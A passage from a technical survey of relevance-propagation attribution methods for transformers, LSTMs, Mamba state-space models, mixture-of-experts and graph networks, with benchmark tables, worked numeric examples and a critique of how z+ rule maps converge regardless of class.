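A test can avoid removing words by using a task in which the important word is known in advance. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* uses subject-verb agreement. In "The letters from the bank are on the table", the verb is plural because of "letters", not the closer noun "bank". The paper has each model predict the verb in about 29,000 real sentences, then explains the difference between the model's scores for the singular and plural forms, which a good map should attribute to the subject.

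They compared CP-LRP and AttnLRP with ALTI-Logit, a method by Ferrando and colleagues that follows the skip connections and adds up what each block contributed to the final score. ALTI-Logit also treats attention weights as constants, but it doesn't trace the contributions of feed-forward layers any further back. The table shows how often one of the two most relevant tokens belonged to the subject. "Gradient" means the size of the gradient, not multiplied by the input.

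| Model | ALTI-Logit | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient | Gradient × Input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | – | 0.688 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.292 | 0.080 |
| BERT-large | – | 0.560 | 0.641 | 0.555 | 0.212 | 0.080 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.867 | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.592 | 0.262 | 0.277 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.579 | 0.321 | 0.277 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.283 | 0.365 | 0.241 |
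| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.614 | 0.747 | 0.885 | 0.275 | 0.377 | 0.241 |

AttnLRP is well ahead on both Llama models but comes third on GPT-2, behind ALTI-Logit and CP-LRP. On BERT-base, the plain gradient does as well as AttnLRP. The GPT-2 result is more convincing because two of the researchers had also developed AttnLRP and had no reason to look for a case where it loses.

They could not explain why the model families differ. Gates may be part of the answer, since Llama has them, GPT-2 doesn't, and AttnLRP's rule for gates helped on Llama 2. But AttnLRP beats CP-LRP on BERT, which has no gates either. The position of the normalisation layers doesn't fit the pattern, because GPT-2 and Llama both normalise before each block and BERT normalises after it. So researchers can't yet predict from a new transformer's design which rule set will work better, and have to test both.

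The test has weaknesses. The known answer is based on grammar, but a model might get the verb right by using other words, such as "many" or "these". Labelling errors can also have a large effect. An earlier version of this benchmark always labelled the first subject in the sentence as the answer, even if it belonged to another verb. On GPT-2 small, this error lowered one of ALTI-Logit's accuracy scores from 0.81 to about 0.60.

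The results also depend on the measure. When the researchers checked whether the subject had positive relevance and every other token had zero or negative relevance, CP-LRP and AttnLRP did worse than random scores on every model. They concluded that this measure is unsuitable, because other words can reasonably have positive relevance. If they are right, the sign of a single word's score is hard to interpret, even on a task this simple.

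### Relevance for positions

A transformer cannot tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog" unless its designers encode the position of each token. Some models add a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector. Llama and many others use rotary encoding, which rotates every query and key by an angle that depends on its position. ALiBi adds to each match score a term that depends on the distance between the two tokens.

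Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that earlier versions of LRP for transformers lose the relevance that belongs to positions. For learned position vectors the loss is easy to see. The network's first block receives the sum of the token vector $E_i$ and the position vector $P_i$, so the epsilon rule gives the position

$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon}\, R(P_i + E_i).$$

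A map that shows only the token's share leaves this part out. The omitted part made up 17%, 22% and 9% of the total relevance in three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer.

For rotary encoding, Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation as another factor in a product. They divide relevance equally between the factors, so in every layer the rotation receives half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key, regardless of how much the position matters. Even at position zero, where the rotation leaves the query and key unchanged, it receives half. The resulting "position" score also depends on the words, because a word's content affects how much relevance its query and key receive.

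ALiBi causes a different problem. Bakish and colleagues split the relevance of a distance, which is one position minus another, in proportion to the two positions. For neighbouring words at positions 101 and 100, the distance is 1, so each share is about a hundred times as large as the incoming relevance. Nearly equal and opposite values cause the same instability at a skip connection. Bakish and colleagues tested their rules only on models with rotary and learned encodings, not on models with ALiBi.

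They added the positional relevance to AttnLRP's scores and compared the combined map with AttnLRP alone. On Llama 2-7b, they measured how much the output changed as they left out the least relevant words of film reviews, and the error fell from 7.63 to 6.52. A similar error fell from 66.4 to 61.3 on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3-8B. The improvement for predicting the next word was about 3%. In DeiT, the combined map was better at identifying pixels the classifier could do without, but it was worse than AttnLRP at identifying pixels the classifier needed in three of six comparisons.

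However, the gains may not come from the treatment of positions. The method keeps only the positive part of each score in each layer, then adds these parts to make the final map. Bakish and colleagues prove that their rule for rotary encoding conserves relevance, but dropping the negative parts breaks conservation in the final map and removes any evidence against the output. When they removed the mechanism that keeps positive contributions from different layers apart, the results on Llama 2-7b became worse than AttnLRP's on three of four measures. They don't report the obvious control, which is to sum the positive parts of AttnLRP's own relevance layer by layer, without any rule for positions.

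The meaning of a positional score is also in question. Bakish and colleagues construct a small attention head whose output depends only on positions, and they call earlier LRP methods unfaithful because those methods give every token a score of zero. But changing the words in that example does not affect the output, so zero is the correct score for the words. The positions do matter, and one could test their scores by shuffling the words or changing the encodings. Bakish and colleagues instead tested their maps by deleting tokens, which removes content and position together.

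### Fixed weights again in vision transformers

Some newer work on images has gone back to leaving the attention weights out. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes DAVE, a method that Wróbel and colleagues published the same year. Like CP-LRP, DAVE holds the attention weights and normalisation statistics fixed and sends relevance through the values only. DAVE mainly addresses a fault that AttnLRP and CP-LRP do not. A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches, and their edges often show up in the attribution map as a grid.

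DAVE suppresses the grid by computing maps for several copies of the image, each slightly shifted or flipped, then undoing the change on each map and averaging the results. The object stays in the same place in all the corrected maps, but the grid falls in a different place in each and averages out. This requires a separate explanation for each altered image, so it loses some of the speed that makes rule-based attribution attractive.

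*Playing the Network Backward* also keeps the attention weights fixed in its rules for ViT-B-16. When an ordinary gradient passes through the whole attention block instead, a measure of how well the relevance falls on the labelled object drops from 0.711 to 0.624. That comparison doesn't include AttnLRP's softmax rule, and the paper's other settings were chosen to do well on the same measure. Still, the drop fits Achtibat and colleagues' results for vision transformers, where sending relevance through the attention weights added very little once the linear layers had a suitable rule.

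## What happens in recurrent, state-space, mixture-of-experts and graph networks?

Several other architectures, like attention, multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. Recurrent and state-space networks multiply a stored signal by a gate, mixture-of-experts networks multiply each expert's output by a weight, and graph networks multiply each node's features by the connections between nodes. AttnLRP's rule for products, which divides relevance equally between the factors, does badly in standard LSTMs but well in the gates of newer models, so the right way to divide relevance depends on what the factors do.

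### LSTM gates

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory from step to step. The memory after step $t$ is

$$c_t = i_t z_t + f_t c_{t-1}.$$

Here $z_t$ is the new signal, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it enters the memory, and the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory stays. A third gate scales the output. Each gate is a sigmoid, so its value lies between 0 and 1. The epsilon rule can divide relevance at the addition, but it doesn't cover the products.

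In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) proposed giving all the relevance of a gated product to the signal and none to the gate. They argued that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass. A nearly closed gate makes the product small, so it gets only a small share of the relevance at the next addition.

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) showed that deep Taylor decomposition gives some support for this rule. At a root point, the product of gate and signal must be zero. A sigmoid gate never reaches zero, so the signal must, and the nearest root leaves the gate unchanged. The gate's distance from the root is therefore zero, and so is its relevance. The derivation is exact if the signal is linear or passes through a ReLU. It is an approximation for standard LSTMs,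 because they use the hyperbolic tangent, which flattens out at large values.

To see the rule's advantages and drawbacks, suppose one word supplies a signal of 4 and another supplies the gate's input. If that input is 1.1, the gate is 0.75 and the output is 4 × 0.75 = 3. If it is −1.1, the gate is 0.25 and the output is 1.

| | Gate at 0.75: signal word | Gate at 0.75: gate word | Gate at 0.25: signal word | Gate at 0.25: gate word |
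|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the signal | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal division | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient × Input | 3 | 0.82 | 1 | −0.82 |
| Leave-one-out | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Assigning all the relevance to the signal gives the signal word exactly the right score but gives the gate word none. Dividing the relevance equally gives the gate word a positive score in both cases, even when that word closes the gate and lowers the output.

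Splitting relevance equally between the gate and the signal does further damage because the memory passes through a forget gate at every step. Each gate halves the memory's relevance, so a word read ten steps earlier receives at most 1/1,024 of it. If the signal receives all the relevance instead, the word's share shrinks only by the values of the forget gates. Ten gates with values of 0.95 leave about 60%, the same fraction of the word's contribution that remains in the network's memory.

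### Testing the gate rules

In 2017, Arras and colleagues tested their rule on an LSTM that rated sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale. They deleted up to five words from each of 1,849 sentences, and accuracy changed more when they chose the words by LRP relevance than by squared gradient. The squared gradient is a weak baseline for this test because it is never negative, so it can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

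The 2019 experiments are more informative because they compare several gate rules on the same network. Giving all relevance to the signal did about as well as leave-one-out at finding the words that supported the correct class. Dividing relevance equally and dividing it in proportion to the factors' values, as Ding and colleagues had done for translation, both did barely better than a random order.

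Arras and colleagues then used a task with a known answer, training 50 LSTMs with one memory cell each to add two marked numbers in a longer sequence. A good explanation should give each of the two numbers relevance in proportion to its value and give the other numbers none.

| Method | Correlation, first number | Correlation, second number | Relevance on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the signal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
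| Gradient × Input | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Equal division | 0.29 | 0.51 | 54% |
| Proportional division | 0.01 | 0.10 | 18% |

Under equal division, the earlier number has the lower correlation, as one would expect if relevance halves at every step.

When the task was to subtract the second number from the first, only Gradient × Input and the signal rule passed. Leave-one-out placed just 25% of its total score on the two numbers that mattered, so removing irrelevant numbers often changed the output. This is probably because removal replaced a number with zero, while every number in the training sequences was at least 0.5. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) concludes from such a toy task that leave-one-out is unreliable on LSTMs. This complicates using it as a standard for judging other methods, even on a network with a single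 memory cell.

### When the gate carries the evidence

The addition task suits the signal rule because the numbers to be added can be negative. Gate values can't be, so the network has to pass the numbers through the signal. If the numbers were all positive, an LSTM could store them in its gates instead. Arras and colleagues report that the rule's results also got worse when they gave the LSTM more memory cells, and they suspect that it was storing numbers in its gates in that case too.

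A simple game illustrates the problem. An agent moves along a line and collects coins, but the coins count only after it has picked up a moneybag. An LSTM trained to predict the final reward used the moneybag to open its input gate and then added up the coins. When the attribution rule assigned all relevance to the signal, the coins received relevance but the moneybag received none. When the rule divided relevance equally or proportionally between the gate and the signal, the moneybag and the moves leading to it also received relevance.

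The LSTM in the game had no forget gate, so equal division didn't halve the memory's relevance at every step. That probably explains why equal division worked there and failed on film reviews. But the evidence from the game consists of maps for individual episodes, and some relevance got stuck in the gate at the first time step.

Ignoring the gates doesn't remove all effects of context, because the signal in a standard LSTM also depends on the previous output. In the 2017 maps for the class "very negative", "n't" had negative relevance before "waste" and positive relevance before "funny". A word can still receive relevance for changing the meaning of its neighbours if its influence passes through the signal.

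### Selective state-space models

A state-space model also carries a memory, or state, along a sequence:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t.$$

In earlier state-space models, $A$, $B$ and $C$ were the same for every token, so the layer was linear and the epsilon rule applied. *Mamba* (2023) introduced an architecture that computes them from the current token, so it can keep some information and discard the rest. Its computing time grows linearly with sequence length, while that of a transformer's attention grows quadratically. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes the transition in Mamba-2, a later version, as a decay factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input.

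This dependence breaks conservation. Suppose the state is 4, the new token has a value of 0.69, $B_t$ is 1 and $A_t = e^{-x_t}$, so a larger token value erases more of the state. $A_t$ is then about 0.5, so half of the old state remains and the new state is about 2 + 0.69 = 2.69.

| | Old state | New token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 2 | −0.69 | 1.31 |
| $A_t$ treated as a constant | 2 | 0.69 | 2.69 |
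| Leave-one-out | 2 | −1.31 | 0.69 |

Gradient × Input returns about half of the relevance it should. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, restore the total by detaching $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$. The epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0$ then gives feature $i$ of the new token

$$R(x_{t,i}) = \sum_j \frac{x_{t,i}\, b_{ij}}{\sum_k x_{t,k}\, b_{kj} + \sum_k h_{t-1,k}\, a_{kj}}\, R(h_{t,j}),$$

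where $a_{kj}$ and $b_{ij}$ are the entries of the detached matrices that feed unit $j$ of the state. The old state receives the remaining share.

With this repair, as with CP-LRP, a token's score includes what the token added but not how it changed the model's treatment of other tokens. In the example, the new token added 0.69 but erased 2, so its score of +0.69 has the wrong sign. This could matter for a word such as "however" if a model uses it to discard an earlier judgement.

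MambaLRP repairs two other operations. The first is SiLU, an activation function that multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input, $y = x \cdot \sigma(x)$. MambaLRP detaches the sigmoid, treating it as a constant, so relevance passes through unchanged. The second is a gate that multiplies the output of the state-space layer. Here MambaLRP divides relevance equally between the gate and the output. For normalisation layers, it uses the rule of Ali and colleagues.

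### How well MambaLRP works

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the sum of the attribution scores with the model's output on film reviews and ImageNet. The sum was far from the output for Gradient × Input but close for MambaLRP, where biases caused the remaining differences. The researchers then measured faithfulness by the area between the two deletion curves, where a larger area is better. Vim-S is a version of Mamba for images. The attention-based method rewrites Mamba's layers as attention matrices and combines these with gradients.

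| Method | Mamba-130M, medical biographies | Mamba-2.8B, medical biographies | Mamba-2.8B, film reviews | Vim-S, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.20 | −1.43 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.30 | 1.94 | 0.32 | 1.22 |
| Attention-based | 3.13 | 5.33 | 0.34 | 2.68 |
| LRP with the normalisation rule only | 2.22 | 5.31 | 0.82 | 2.55 |
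| MambaLRP | 3.91 | 7.08 | 1.16 | 4.72 |

MambaLRP is clearly ahead, although over half of its improvement on Gradient × Input in each column comes from the normalisation rule, which was designed for transformers. An ablation shows what the three newer repairs contribute:

| Version | Film reviews | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All three repairs | 1.98 | 4.72 |
| Without the SiLU repair | 1.94 | 4.62 |
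| Without the gate repair | 1.72 | 4.02 |
| Gate treated as a constant | 1.58 | 3.59 |
| Without the state-space repair | 0.58 | 0.14 |

Repairing the state-space layer matters most, and repairing SiLU hardly matters. The effects of the repairs are also not additive. The 0.14 on ImageNet is far below the 2.55 for LRP with only the normalisation rule, so making two of the three repairs was worse than making none, unless that baseline handles the state-space layer in some other way.

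The gamma rule, which accounted for most of the improvement on the vision transformer ViT-B-16, barely helps on Vim-S. Using it in the convolutions raises the score from 4.68 to 4.72, but extending it to the linear layers lowers the score to 4.20. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tried only $\gamma = 0.25$ in this comparison, whereas AttnLRP used 0.05 for most linear layers, so a smaller value might work better.

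The MambaLRP paper also uses the method to examine how far back in a text a Mamba model draws information. On 127 long documents, the ten tokens most relevant to the next word were mostly among the last few, but some came from much earlier. In another test, a model had to retrieve a passkey hidden among repeated filler sentences, and the most relevant tokens coincided with the passkey. This is an easy case for an explanation method because only the passkey was useful for the answer.

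### Gated feed-forward layers

The Mamba ablation contradicts the findings from LSTMs. Treating Mamba's gate as a constant conserves relevance, but it scores lower than leaving the gate unmodified, which counts the product twice.

One reason may be that the gates are different. Mamba's gate uses SiLU, as do the gates in the feed-forward layers of Llama and many other language models:

$$y = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big).$$

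The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors. SiLU grows with its input instead of staying between 0 and 1, and it is zero when its input is zero, so it can carry as much information as the signal. For example, with a gate input of 2 and a signal of 3, the product is about 5.3. Removing either input makes the product zero, so leave-one-out gives both the same score, as equal division does. An LSTM gate, by contrast, stays half open when its input is removed.

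The other difference is how often relevance passes through a gate. Moving backward, relevance crosses a feed-forward gate once per layer, and a skip connection bypasses the block. In an LSTM, the halving happens at every time step, and no connection bypasses the gate. Mamba also has a product at every time step, but MambaLRP uses detaching there and applies equal division only to the gate outside the recurrence.

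Equal division at the gates helped on Llama 2, as it did on Mamba. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not try detaching the signal instead of the gate, because that would cut off the path that carries information over long distances. A feed-forward layer has no such path, so the argument for detaching the gate rather than the signal is weaker there.

### The choice of expert

A mixture-of-experts network replaces a feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, the experts. A router scores the experts for each token, keeps the few with the highest scores and adds up their weighted outputs:

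$$y = \sum_{k \in S(x)} g_k(x)\, E_k(x).$$

Here $S(x)$ is the set of experts the router keeps, and $g_k$ is the weight of expert $k$. Open language models of this kind include Mixtral and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

Ordinary rules can explain the output of each expert. The model multiplies that output by a router weight, so one can treat the weight as a constant or give it half the relevance. Giving it half worked better on Mixtral, but neither option explains why the selected set $S(x)$ contains these experts and not others.

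A network with two experts illustrates the gap. The inputs are $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$. Expert A outputs $x_1$ and expert B outputs $-x_1$. The router gives A a score of $x_2$ and B a constant score of 0.5, then assigns a weight of 1 to the expert with the higher score. Here A wins and the output is 3. If $x_2$ were 0, B would win and the output would be −3.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
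| LRP or Gradient × Input | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, choice held fixed | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Leave-one-out | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The second input, $x_2$, has twice the effect of the first, but every backward method assigns it zero relevance. Expert A's weight stays at 1 for small changes in $x_2$, so even a rule that propagates relevance through the weight assigns none to $x_2$. Expert B also gets no relevance because it contributes nothing to the output, so the map doesn't show that B would have reversed the result.

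Keeping two or more experts helps only partly. The experts' weights then vary with their scores, so relevance can reach the router. That relevance shows how the router balances the experts it kept, but not why it rejected the others. If the router applies softmax to all the scores before discarding any, the rejected scores slightly affect the weights, but relevance still doesn't capture the jump in the output when the choice of experts changes. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) points out that these networks can be discontinuous, so the gradient is undefined at the points where the routing changes, and proposes a more general theory of relevance that would cover them.

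To measure the effect of routing, Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, tested Integrated Gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, an open mixture-of-experts model, using 60 factual questions. The method's scores should add up to the change in output between the baseline and the actual input. Along the path between these two inputs, the router may switch experts, which makes the output jump. The gradient doesn't capture this jump, as in the second row of the table above.

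When the router reselected experts at every point on the path, the median unexplained share was 121% with 50 steps and 47% with 200. Keeping the same experts throughout lowered these figures to 37% and 17%. Pilot runs on Mixtral and a Qwen model showed a similar pattern, although fixing the experts didn't eliminate the error there either.

Fixing the router's choice of experts makes the scores add up better, but they then explain a simpler model in which the experts never change. LRP fixes the choice automatically, because it makes a single backward pass through the experts that the router kept for the actual input. The effect of switching experts is therefore left out without showing up as missing relevance, whereas Integrated Gradients at least leaves an unexplained remainder as a warning.

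The size of that remainder poorly predicts whether the token ranking is useful. On the same model, Nguyen found that Integrated Gradients beat random rankings on 91% of the predicted tokens in a deletion test and 78% in an insertion test. The rankings with the largest remainders were only slightly worse than the rest.

One can explain the router separately. In the example, the margin between the two scores is $x_2 - 0.5$, and attributing this margin to the inputs correctly identifies $x_2$ as the reason for choosing A. *RouterInterp* (2026) attributes routing margins in gpt-oss-20b to features found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to break a model's activations into more interpretable parts. In all five layers tested, features chosen by gradient-based attribution predicted the router's choice of expert better than features chosen by two simpler criteria. This explains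 one routing decision in terms of features inside the model. Explaining an output in terms of the prompt would require tracing those features back to the words and combining the results for every layer and token, along with the effect that a different choice would have had.

### Walks through a graph

Graph neural networks work on data such as molecules, where the nodes are atoms and the connections are bonds. Each layer first adds up the features of a node's neighbours and then transforms the result:

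$$Z_t = \Lambda H_{t-1}, \qquad H_t = \mathcal{C}_t(Z_t).$$

The matrix $\Lambda$ contains the connections between nodes, usually including one from each node to itself, and $H_t$ contains the features of all nodes after layer $t$. The function $\mathcal{C}_t$ is a small neural network applied to each node separately.

Ordinary LRP can run on a graph network by treating the connection matrix $\Lambda$ as a constant and passing relevance back to the nodes' initial features. But the connections are also part of the input, and every layer uses them. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, argue that a node's score may therefore reflect only its role in the first layer. We can't tell from the score whether the node matters by itself or because of what it connects.

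In a chain of three nodes, A–B–C, the initial values are 4, 1 and 1. Each of two layers replaces every node's value with the sum of its own value and its neighbours' values, and the output is C's final value. The output is 8, of which LRP attributes 4 to A, 2 to B and 2 to C. Yet removing B lowers the output to 1, because A can reach C only through B. LRP's score for B accounts for B's initial value but omits its role in connecting A to C.

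Treating the connections as the inputs causes a different error. Every contribution to the output passes through one connection per layer, so doubling the value of every connection in this two-layer network multiplies the output by four. By the scaling argument for products, the Gradient × Input scores therefore add up to 16, twice the output of 8. In a network with $T$ layers and no biases, the scores add up to $T$ times the output.

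GNN-LRP, the method of Schnake and colleagues, scores walks instead of nodes or single connections. A walk is a sequence of nodes that information passes through, one per layer. The chain has five walks that end at C after two layers:

| Walk | Relevance |
|---|---|
| A → B → C | 4 |
| B → B → C | 1 |
| B → C → C | 1 |
| C → B → C | 1 |
| C → C → C | 1 |

The scores add up to 8. The four walks that pass through B account for 7 of that, which equals the effect of removing B. The match is exact because this network is linear. With ReLUs, removing a node can also switch other units on or off, so the two values may differ.

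To compute a walk's score, GNN-LRP starts at the last node and divides its relevance among the connections that lead into it. It then follows one connection and divides only the relevance that came through it, and continues to the first layer. For a layer that applies a ReLU to a weighted sum, feature $j$ of node $J$ receives

$$R_{jKL\dots} = \sum_{k \in K} \frac{\lambda_{JK}\, h_j\, w^{\uparrow}_{jk}}{\sum_{J'} \sum_{j' \in J'} \lambda_{J'K}\, h_{j'}\, w^{\uparrow}_{j'k}}\, R_{kL\dots}, \qquad w^{\uparrow} = w + \gamma \max(0, w).$$

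Here $\lambda_{JK}$ is the connection from $J$ to $K$, and the letters after $K$ denote the rest of the walk. This is the gamma rule applied to one walk at a time. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives a nested version of Gradient × Input, which Schnake and colleagues use as their baseline. It has the same problems with biases and deep networks as ordinary Gradient × Input.

The method has been applied to a sentiment classifier that reads sentences as grammar trees, a network that predicts properties of molecules, and an image classifier in which the pixels form a grid. Walks are a natural unit for such data. In a sentence tree, for example, a walk can connect a negation to the word it negates, whereas separate scores for the two words leave the reader to infer the connection.

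The main drawback is the number of walks, which can reach $M^{L+1}$ for a graph with $M$ nodes and a network with $L$ layers (*Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, 2026). For a molecule of 20 atoms, a three-layer network allows up to 160,000 walks, and a four-layer network allows up to 3.2 million. Most of these have no relevance because they require connections that the molecule lacks, but the number still grows exponentially with depth.

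Many questions don't require the score of each walk. The relevance of a group of atoms, for example, is the sum over all walks that stay inside the group, which can be computed layer by layer without listing the walks. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses a similar procedure to find the highest-scoring walks in polynomial time. Its search is exact for walks between individual units but only approximate for walks between whole nodes, which are the ones a chemist would want to read. A short list of top walks can also miss evidence spread over many weak ones. In the chain, the strongest walk accounts for only half of the output.

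## Can relevance be conserved and the map still be wrong?

Conservation is a weak constraint on a map. Even a rule that gives the whole output to the first pixel of every image satisfies it. One can write a layer's rule as a matrix in which each column lists the shares of one upper unit's relevance that go to the units below. Conservation requires only that every column add up to 1. Under the first-pixel rule, every column is (1, 0, 0, …), so the map doesn't depend on how relevance was distributed among the upper units, and the maps for "cat" and "dog" differ only in overall size.

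Nobody would use that rule. But several popular rules give nearly proportional columns once one multiplies the matrices of enough layers together.

### Maps that don't change with the class

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) tested for this fault in deep Taylor decomposition, the alpha-beta rule, Excitation Backprop, DeepLIFT, and Guided Backpropagation with its relatives Deconv and RectGrad. It also tested PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which estimate from the data which part of a unit's input is signal and which is noise. Some of these methods overlap, since deep Taylor decomposition and Excitation Backprop both apply the z+ rule to layers that follow a ReLU. The networks were a six-layer classifier for CIFAR-10, VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

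One test compared the map for an image's true class with the map for a random class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 when they are identical. The similarity was very close to 1 for one group of methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. On VGG-16, the z+ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were almost indistinguishable.

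Adebayo and colleagues proposed another test in 2018. It replaces the network's trained parameters with random ones, starting at the last layer and working down. If the map stays the same, it can't depend on what those layers had learned. The same group of methods failed, with similarities between the new and original maps close to 1 even after the randomisation had reached the convolutional layers.

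To find out where the information disappears, Sixt and colleagues devised a measure called cosine similarity convergence. It leaves the network alone and randomises the relevance. They filled a late layer with random relevance scores, propagated them down, and repeated this with a second set of random scores. At each lower layer they compared the two resulting vectors, $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a^\top b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}.$$

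A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, so the starting relevance no longer affects the pattern. With five random vectors for each of 200 images, almost every method reached at least 0.99. On the six-layer network, the median for the z+ rule was above 0.999999.

Sixt and colleagues summarise their finding as a failure of every method except DeepLIFT, but the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0$ also passed. They classed it as a gradient method because it equals Gradient × Input on ReLU networks. The finding therefore applies to particular propagation rules, not to LRP as a whole. All the converging methods reached a cosine of 0.99, but two vectors of equal length with that cosine still differ by 14% of their length. The near-perfect values for the z+ rule are much stronger evidence than 0.99.

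### Why the differences disappear

The z+ rule uses only non-negative shares, so each unit receives a non-negatively weighted sum of the relevance in the layer above, which blurs differences. In a simple example, every layer has two units and uses the same shares. The first unit sends 0.7 of its relevance to the first unit below and 0.3 to the second. The second unit sends 0.4 to the first unit below and 0.6 to the second.

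| Layers passed | All relevance starts on the first unit | All relevance starts on the second unit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |
| 5 | (0.5725, 0.4275) | (0.5700, 0.4300) | 0.0024 |

Every vector in the table sums to 1, so relevance is conserved throughout. The difference between the two starting points shrinks to 0.3 of its previous size at each layer, so after five layers both give practically the same map.

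Sixt and colleagues prove a general version. If a sequence of non-negative matrices settles towards a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal, their product tends towards a matrix of rank one, meaning that all its columns are multiples of one vector $c$:

$$C = c\,\gamma^\top, \qquad C v = (\gamma^\top v)\, c.$$

For any relevance $v$ from the layer above, the result is $c$ times a single number. Rescaling the heatmap for display removes the number's magnitude, so only its sign can still show. Sixt and colleagues saw some maps flip sign when they randomised the last layer.

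The vector $c$ still depends on the image, because the z+ shares depend on the activations in the lower layers. The maps therefore follow the edges and textures that the early layers respond to. They look plausible because, in a photograph of one object, these edges and textures usually belong to the object.

### Depth, skip connections and negative shares

The theorem concerns an infinite sequence of layers, and Arras, Osman and Samek suggested in 2022 that real networks are too shallow for it to matter. They had found that z+ maps located the right objects in a task where a network answers questions about pictures of simple shapes. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, repeated the experiment with a network that answered 93.47% of the questions correctly. They compared 1,000 maps for the correct answer with maps for a wrong answer of the same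 type, such as "cube" instead of "sphere", and saw no difference. When they changed the question instead, the maps highlighted other objects.

The network's design explains both results. It pairs up all 64 positions of its 8×8 feature map and attaches the encoded question to each pair. The question therefore affects activations before the later layers compute an answer, and the z+ shares depend on activations. The map can show which objects match the question but not what determined the network's answer. A map with this fault can still score well at locating objects.

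Skip connections slow the convergence. Suppose each block of a residual network uses the shares from the table and its skip path returns relevance unchanged. If relevance divides evenly between the two paths, each block shrinks the difference to 0.65 of its previous value instead of 0.3. After the 16 blocks of a ResNet-50, about 0.001 of the original difference remains, compared with about 0.000000004 without skip paths. If 90% of the relevance takes the skip path, 0.31 remains. The amount of convergence in a residual network therefore depends on how the implementer chose to split relevance at the additions, because conservation doesn't determine the split. Sixt and colleagues still measured convergence on ResNet-50.

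Negative shares can prevent it. In the small network with hidden units $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, one can place 1 unit of relevance on either hidden unit and compare the resulting maps:

| Rule | Starting on $h_1$ | Starting on $h_2$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon rule, ε = 0 | (0.67, 0.33) | (2, −1) | 1.33 |
| Gamma rule, γ = 0.25 | (0.67, 0.33) | (1.67, −0.67) | 1.00 |
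| Gamma rule, γ = 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | (1.33, −0.33) | 0.67 |
| z+ rule | (0.67, 0.33) | (1, 0) | 0.33 |

The z+ rule removes two thirds of the difference in one layer, while the epsilon rule increases it by a third. If every layer did the same, the differences would keep growing under the epsilon rule, which resembles the noise that people complain of in its maps. The gamma rule lies in between, so the choice of $\gamma$ partly determines how much information from the later layers survives, although users normally tune it to make the maps less noisy.

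The measurements fit this explanation. The alpha-beta rule subtracts a share for negative contributions, but it still converged with the usual weights of 2 and 1. With weights of 5 and 4, it converged less strongly on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50. Larger weights avoid convergence but produce noisy maps. The best evidence for the mechanism comes from DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance influence each other in the linear layers. When Sixt and colleagues kept the two separate, DeepLIFT converged too.

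The argument for non-negative matrices applies to attention rollout, because the attention matrices it multiplies have no negative entries. In a language model where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the product tends to move all the weight to the first token. This may be one reason rollout did worse than a random order on Llama 2-7b in Achtibat and colleagues' tests. The argument doesn't apply to CP-LRP and AttnLRP on language models, where they mostly use the epsilon rule.

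### How mixed rule sets fare

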